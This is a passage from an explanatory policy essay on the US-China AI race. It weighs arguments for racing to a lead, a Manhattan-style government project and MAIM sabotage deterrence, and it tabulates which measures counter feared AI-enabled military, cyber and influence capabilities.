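Supporters of racing think peace is more likely if the country they trust is clearly ahead. A rival would hesitate to start a war against an opponent with better weapons, and it might give up an expensive race it could not win. Aschenbrenner adds that a comfortable lead would give the United States time to slow down and deal with safety problems, which would be too risky if China were only weeks behind. Kreps's case for a faster race depends on openness rather than on one side being ahead.

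One version of this strategy is a huge government project. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, has proposed an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Hendrycks and colleagues object that satellites could easily find its main site, that many of the researchers it needed would be Chinese nationals, and that China would not wait quietly for the United States to finish.

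A lead can deter a rival only once it exists, and while the leader is still building it, the rival has a reason to attack. Racing could also make an accident more likely if developers neglected safety. China can make the same argument for racing as the United States, but they cannot both be ahead. If both race, they end up in the situation that Abraham and colleagues describe.

The American atomic monopoly gives some support to both sides of this argument, since it may have made Stalin more cautious but also spurred him to build his own bomb. A modest lead seems safer than an overwhelming one, because it might discourage aggression without making the rival fear for its survival. Mazarr's aim of not falling decisively behind fits a modest lead better than trying to become unbeatable does, though a rival might not be able to tell which goal the United States was pursuing.

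### Which proposals help against which capabilities?

| Feared capability | Measures most likely to help | What they leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Disarming nuclear strike | Protected nuclear forces and limits on missile defence | Steady pressure that never seems worth a nuclear war |
| New conventional weapons | Countermeasures and standards that make weapons recognisable | Weapons nobody has thought of |
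| Disabling cyberattack | Resilient networks, better tracing of attackers and an incident channel | Hidden access that the victim never finds |
| Influence operations | Public resilience and secure ways for leaders to communicate | Slow loss of trust, including from domestic causes |
| Sudden acceleration in AI research | Inspections and the threat of sabotage | Secret projects and mistaken alarms |

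MAIM covers the widest range of future capabilities, because stopping one AI project would stop every weapon it might have invented. It does much less about capabilities that existing AI can already provide, since sabotaging the training of a new model would not remove the hacking tools or fake personas a state was already using.

Vaynman and Volpe hope the proposed cartel would keep missiles, warships and military aircraft visibly different from civilian machines. But they acknowledge that military cyber tools and biotechnology were already hard to tell apart from civilian ones, and that AI makes this harder.

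Influence operations get the least attention. Protected missiles and hardened data centres do not stop a state from manipulating voters or misleading a president. Fearon thinks countries might cooperate against AI-designed biological and chemical weapons because they all have reason to fear them, but he expects cooperation against propaganda and subversion to be even harder. Each government would have to defend its own public debate, and a democracy would have to do so without letting officials decide which opinions people may hear.
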